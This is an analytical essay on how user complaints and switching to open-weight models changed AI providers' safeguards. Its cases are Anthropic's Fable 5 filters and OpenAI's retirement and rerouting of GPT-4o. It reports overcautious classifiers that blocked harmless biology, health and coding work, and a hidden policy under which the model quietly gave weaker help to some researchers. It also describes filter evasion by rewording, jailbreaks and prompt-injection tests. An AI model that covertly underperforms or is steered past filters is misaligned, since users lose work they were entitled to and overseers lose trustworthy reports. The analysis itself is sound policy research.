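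Frey and Schneider suggest that platforms make petitions binding once they reach a known threshold. They point to Madrid, where the city council must consider any proposal that 1% of the population supports. A binding vote among users would be hard to defend for a biology filter, because most of the people the filter is meant to protect have no account and couldn't vote. But a provider could adopt a rule closer to Madrid's. For example, it could promise that if 50 verified researchers report the same kind of harmless request being blocked, it will review the block within two weeks and publish its decision, which could be to keep the block.

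### When leaving should help those who stay

Exit to open-weight models is more likely to strengthen complaints if users move only some of their work. Unlike a laboratory that has cancelled everything, one that sends its virology questions to DeepSeek and keeps Fable for programming can still check whether the filter has improved, and the provider still has business to lose if it ignores the laboratory's complaints.

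Partial exit can also mislead the provider. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 harmless requests from biologists each week, and the biologists then move 600 of them to another model. The provider now records only 400 blocks a week, as if the filter had improved by 60%.

The provider therefore needs to know why the work moved. A complaint that includes the refused request and an open-weight model's answer gives engineers something to fix and shows that the user has an alternative. Asking customers why they cancelled would also help, but it would miss customers who stayed but stopped sending one kind of request.

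If AI companies behave like the airlines, they will listen most to their most profitable customers. A security firm with a large contract can expect an answer, but a heavy user on a flat subscription may not get one. This is a poor way to find the most damaging false positives, because a malaria researcher may bring in less money than an advertising agency. Less profitable users would have a better chance of getting an answer if a university or professional society complained for many of them at once.

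Complaints also have to reach someone who can change the safeguard. OpenAI's support staff can't override a rejection from its vetted-access programme, so a wrongly rejected researcher gains little by arguing and may as well download an open-weight model. Whoever decides must also check users' claims, since misusers can threaten to leave too. For example, the hacker in Addis Ababa repeatedly told the models that he had permission. A credible threat to leave is a good reason to review a refusal, but the refusal should be lifted only if the request is harmless.

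If Gehlbach's model is right, better open-weight models will at first give complaints more force and later make them rarer. This should happen sooner in security, where users already have good substitutes, than in fields where open-weight models remain weak and people have more reason to stay and argue. A provider whose security customers stop complaining should therefore ask which models they now use before concluding that they are satisfied.

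## What have complaints about AI safeguards changed?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their models after public complaints, once within about a day. They have also resisted larger protests, and they had probably already planned some of the changes users asked for.

### Hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it published a 319-page safety document. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. While the biology and cybersecurity filters openly switched users to Opus 4.8, this measure kept them on Fable 5 and made it less effective, for instance by altering their prompts. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by Mowshowitz on the blog thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than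 0.1% of organisations.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company imposed the restriction because it feared that the model would speed up rivals who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a developer could ignore them.

Researchers began to object within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would help people who say that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research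 group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

By the next day Anthropic had agreed to end the secrecy. It apologised and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. But it kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended it partly on national security grounds, saying foreign adversaries might use Claude to improve their chips. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals.

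Anthropic warned that visible safeguards would produce more false positives. A fallback notice shows users which requests trip the filter, so someone trying to evade the filter can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. To catch the reworded versions, the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden filter can be narrower because it doesn't give evaders this feedback. Mowshowitz quotes one user who claimed that research requests went through if they avoided the word "improve", though the user may have been joking.

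Mowshowitz thinks a visible filter would be less disruptive than a hidden one, even if it affected ten times as many requests, or 3,000 in a million. With a hidden filter, anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage and would have no way to check. The researchers' complaint made the policy more transparent, but probably also stricter for some people who had not triggered the original filter.

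### Two months to retune the biology filter

Anthropic moved more slowly on biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and researchers such as Mike Famulare complained the same month. It released a retuned filter on 7 August, 59 days after launch.

Anthropic trains the filter using a written set of rules for what to block, which it calls the classifier's constitution. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Staff then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Afterwards, people could use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work.

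In June, Adiniaev and colleagues entered 500 health questions, and the filter diverted 243 of them. If the 85% cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic measured applied to these questions, the filter would now divert about 36. The real number could be quite different, because Anthropic did not test them.

Dual-use subjects such as virology stayed blocked on Fable 5, so professional biologists outside the verification programme gained little except a better fallback model. Anthropic began sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

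### The cybersecurity filter

The cybersecurity filter got worse for programmers before it got better. Anthropic added a stricter classifier when Fable 5 returned in July, in response to a complaint from the government rather than from users.

Anthropic then published a detailed list of what the filter was supposed to do, sorting requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Ransomware is prohibited, and writing exploits is high-risk dual-use. Log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to see how it works are benign, so if the filter blocks them it has probably made a mistake. The list makes complaints easier to settle, because a defender who gets a refusal like the ones Hugging Face reported to its providers in July can point to Anthropic's own rule instead of arguing for a new one.

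Later that month Anthropic released Opus 5 with more precise classifiers. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports the company's claim that they would trigger 85% less often than the earlier ones. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the share of tasks interrupted by Anthropic's classifiers fell from 42% to 5%, while those on OpenAI's rival model Sol never triggered. Mowshowitz asked why Anthropic could not apply the same improvement to Fable.

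Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards. paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) explains that any user could now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but requests to write exploits, run penetration tests or examine compiled programs still went to Opus 4.8. Some of the reduction may only have reversed July's tightening, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch in June.

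Fable 5.1's filter was still more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5, because Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin for a model that was better at hacking. Users who get a looser filter on one model may therefore lose part of that gain when a more capable model replaces it.

The safeguards also interfered with work outside security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributed the gap to interruptions by its cyber safeguards, and paddo points out that none of the tasks was about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain some of the difference. Anthropic also blamed "earlier, less precise" safeguards, so the released version might lose fewer points.

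Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price on 9 November but kept strong safeguards in both cybersecurity and biology.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from the service. Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o that month. The company later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

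A second dispute began in September, when ChatGPT started switching sensitive or emotional conversations to a more cautious model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that subscribers were furious that they could not turn this off and often could not tell when it happened. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models message by message and only temporarily. The system was part of an effort to respond better to people in distress.

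On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so two weeks later. The protest peaked around then, but this time OpenAI did not relent.

Only the switching of sensitive conversations was clearly a safeguard, but safety also played a part in the other events. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. It later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements.

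Subscribers could cancel and use another chatbot, but they couldn't take GPT-4o with them because no open-weight copy existed. After the retirement, developers could still reach a November 2024 version through the API, but OpenAI withdrew the later version that ChatGPT users knew best. With open weights, people could have kept the exact model they wanted, and OpenAI could not have switched their sensitive conversations to another one.

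### What the campaigners wrote

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu defined each theme, reason and demand, tested the definitions on samples, and then had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, apply them to the posts. About 93% of the posts were clear enough to analyse.

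Of those, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style or quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
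| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

Another overlapping group of 27,560 posts contained demands. The most common, in 46% of them, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. In 42%, users asked the company to restore or keep GPT-4o. In about 21%, they objected to changes in how the model behaved, including the switching of conversations, and in 20% they wanted more control over which model they used. Fewer than 4% included a request for long-term preservation, a category that included open weights and copies to run at home, even though open weights would have ended the campaigners' dependence on OpenAI.

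Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives. This does not show that few people left, because those who had settled on another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. The percentages also count posts rather than people, and the average account posted about ten times, so the most persistent posters carry more weight.

The coding also has limits. For a sample of 200 posts, Wu compared the reasons assigned by a majority of five AI models with those assigned by a human researcher. Agreement on the six reasons in the table ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wu has not yet checked the themes or the demands this way. Small differences, such as the one between 31% and 29%, therefore mean little. The finding that campaigners had several kinds of reason, and did not just want a familiar product back, is much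 more reliable.

### Did complaints cause the changes?

| Dispute | Who complained | Could they leave? | What changed | What the provider kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | AI researchers and developers | Yes, for a somewhat weaker model | Visible fallback after about a day | The restriction on frontier AI development |
| Fable 5's biology filter, August 2026 | Health researchers and other biology users | Easily for health questions, less easily for research | About 85% fewer fallbacks after two months | Blocks on dual-use biology |
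| Fable's cybersecurity filter, September 2026 | Programmers and security workers | Yes, often to open-weight models | 60% fewer false positives in Fable 5.1 | Blocks on exploits and break-in tests |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Attached users | Yes, but not with GPT-4o | OpenAI restored it that month | GPT-5 as the default |
| GPT-4o's rerouting, September 2025 | Paying subscribers | Yes, but not with GPT-4o | An explanation | The rerouting |
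| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | Attached users | Yes, but not with GPT-4o | Nothing | The retirement |

Complaints have had their clearest success in the dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits. Anthropic had chosen secrecy for a technical reason, so it probably would not have changed course unprompted. Few customers can have cancelled in a single day, though the company may have feared that more would. It had filed for a stock-market listing about a week earlier, which made a public quarrel with developers more damaging than usual. Coverage in Wired and Fortune added to the pressure, but it also brought the complaint to a wider audience, so it is hard to treat the press as a separate cause.

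Anthropic would probably have loosened the biology filter without any public complaints, because it was already planning to improve it. On launch day, the company wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and was working to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Goldman quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Users' reports may still have made the work faster or more accurate. Anthropic invited users to send feedback from its coding tool, give a mistaken fallback a thumbs-down, or file an appeal about an API request, and said that these reports helped it tune the classifiers.

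Anthropic could find out how much the reports mattered by comparing topics that drew many reports with topics that drew few but had a similar false positive rate in June. If the filter improved much more on the topics with many reports, the reports probably influenced what Anthropic worked on.

Commercial pressure could also explain the timing, though much of that pressure came from other closed models. Gemini answered most of the health questions that Fable 5 diverted, and Sol's classifiers did not interfere with FrontierBench. Anthropic had reason to worry about both competitors, whether or not users were moving to open-weight models such as DeepSeek.

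In cybersecurity, alternatives can loosen a safeguard even if nobody leaves or complains, because Anthropic's rules take them into account. The company aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix those that many models can find. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks also depends on what other tools can do. A jailbreak that got a model to identify Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in logging software, would have counted as a real gain for attackers in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

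Under rules like these, each better open-weight model leaves a closed provider with less to block. Anthropic's decision in September to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities fits that reasoning. But "widely available" also covers closed models, so the decision does not show that open-weight models led to it.

The GPT-4o disputes suggest that the number of complaints does not determine the outcome. OpenAI gave in to users in August 2025 but refused in February 2026, when more people were posting. Cost may explain the difference, because in August OpenAI could satisfy users by turning the model back on for a while, but by February users wanted it maintained indefinitely. Like the airlines that Gans and colleagues studied, OpenAI may have weighed that cost against the profit from the customers it would keep. Wu did not measure how many subscribers cancelled or threatened to, so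 the study can't show whether OpenAI made that calculation. The campaign did win users about six more months with GPT-4o.

### Better rules or only looser ones?

Users notice when a filter blocks their harmless requests, but not when it misses someone else's harmful one. Suppose a biology filter receives 100,000 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones a week. It blocks 40,000 of the harmless requests and misses one of the harmful ones. After retraining, it blocks only 6,000 harmless requests. If it still misses one harmful request, the new filter is better. If it misses five, the provider has traded safety for convenience, and whether that was wise depends on what people could do with the four additional answers. Users would see 34,000 fewer blocked requests either way.

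Anthropic published the fall in biology fallbacks but no figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. It says the classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous content, which could be true whether or not it misses more than the old one. An overall miss rate, checked by an outside tester such as CAISI, would help to show whether it does without telling attackers which wordings work.

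Loosening some safeguards can make users safer. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions could hijack Fable 5.1 when it worked as an agent with its normal safeguards on. In one coding test, the classifiers passed 64% of requests to a fallback model. According to paddo, every successful attack hit the fallback. None of the 2,826 answers that came directly from Fable 5.1 gave the attacker what they wanted. The comparison is not entirely fair to the fallback, because the classifiers may have sent it the more dangerous requests. But it suggests that a false positive can both annoy a programmer and leave them with a model that is easier to hijack. A more precise filter would reduce both problems.

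Users' enthusiasm for a model also doesn't reliably show whether it is good for them. Trust and emotional support were the most common reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and many people may have benefited from it. But someone who relied on the model in an unhealthy way might have defended it just as strongly. We can't distinguish these cases from the use of a hashtag, and Wu does not try to infer anyone's psychological state.

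### Whose complaints do providers hear?

The people a safeguard protects seldom speak up for it. A teenager who got a more careful answer because ChatGPT switched models may never have known about the switch, and the would-be victims of a prevented attack have nothing to report. If providers responded only to the volume of complaints, they would keep loosening their filters.

A few people, some of them powerful, do argue for stricter safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports that some security experts warned at the launch that the guardrails might be too weak. Amazon's researchers found a way past the guardrails, and the government's response took the model offline. After restoring it, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks, so people can now complain through it when a filter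 lets too much through.

Among users, prominence seems to matter more than numbers. Lambert, Ball and Howard were well known in the field, and reporters quoted them. They and their allies got the secrecy reversed within about a day, although it directly affected fewer than one organisation in a thousand. The #keep4o campaigners posted for months and drew more than 58 million views, but still lost the model. The researchers' request also cost less to grant, so prominence may not fully explain the difference.

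Large customers also find it easier to get their complaints addressed. Some could not accept the 30-day data rule, so Anthropic worked with its customers on a storage system that they would control. ITPro reports that enterprise customers should get it later this year. A patient who asks whether ovarian cancer is survivable has no account manager to complain to, and may not realise that a fallback is a mistake worth reporting.

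To account for people who never complain, Anthropic could have experts review a random sample of the requests its filters block and judge how many were harmless. Experts could also review a sample of the requests that get through to estimate how much harm the filters miss, but harmful requests are so rare that this sample would have to be large or focus on risky subjects.
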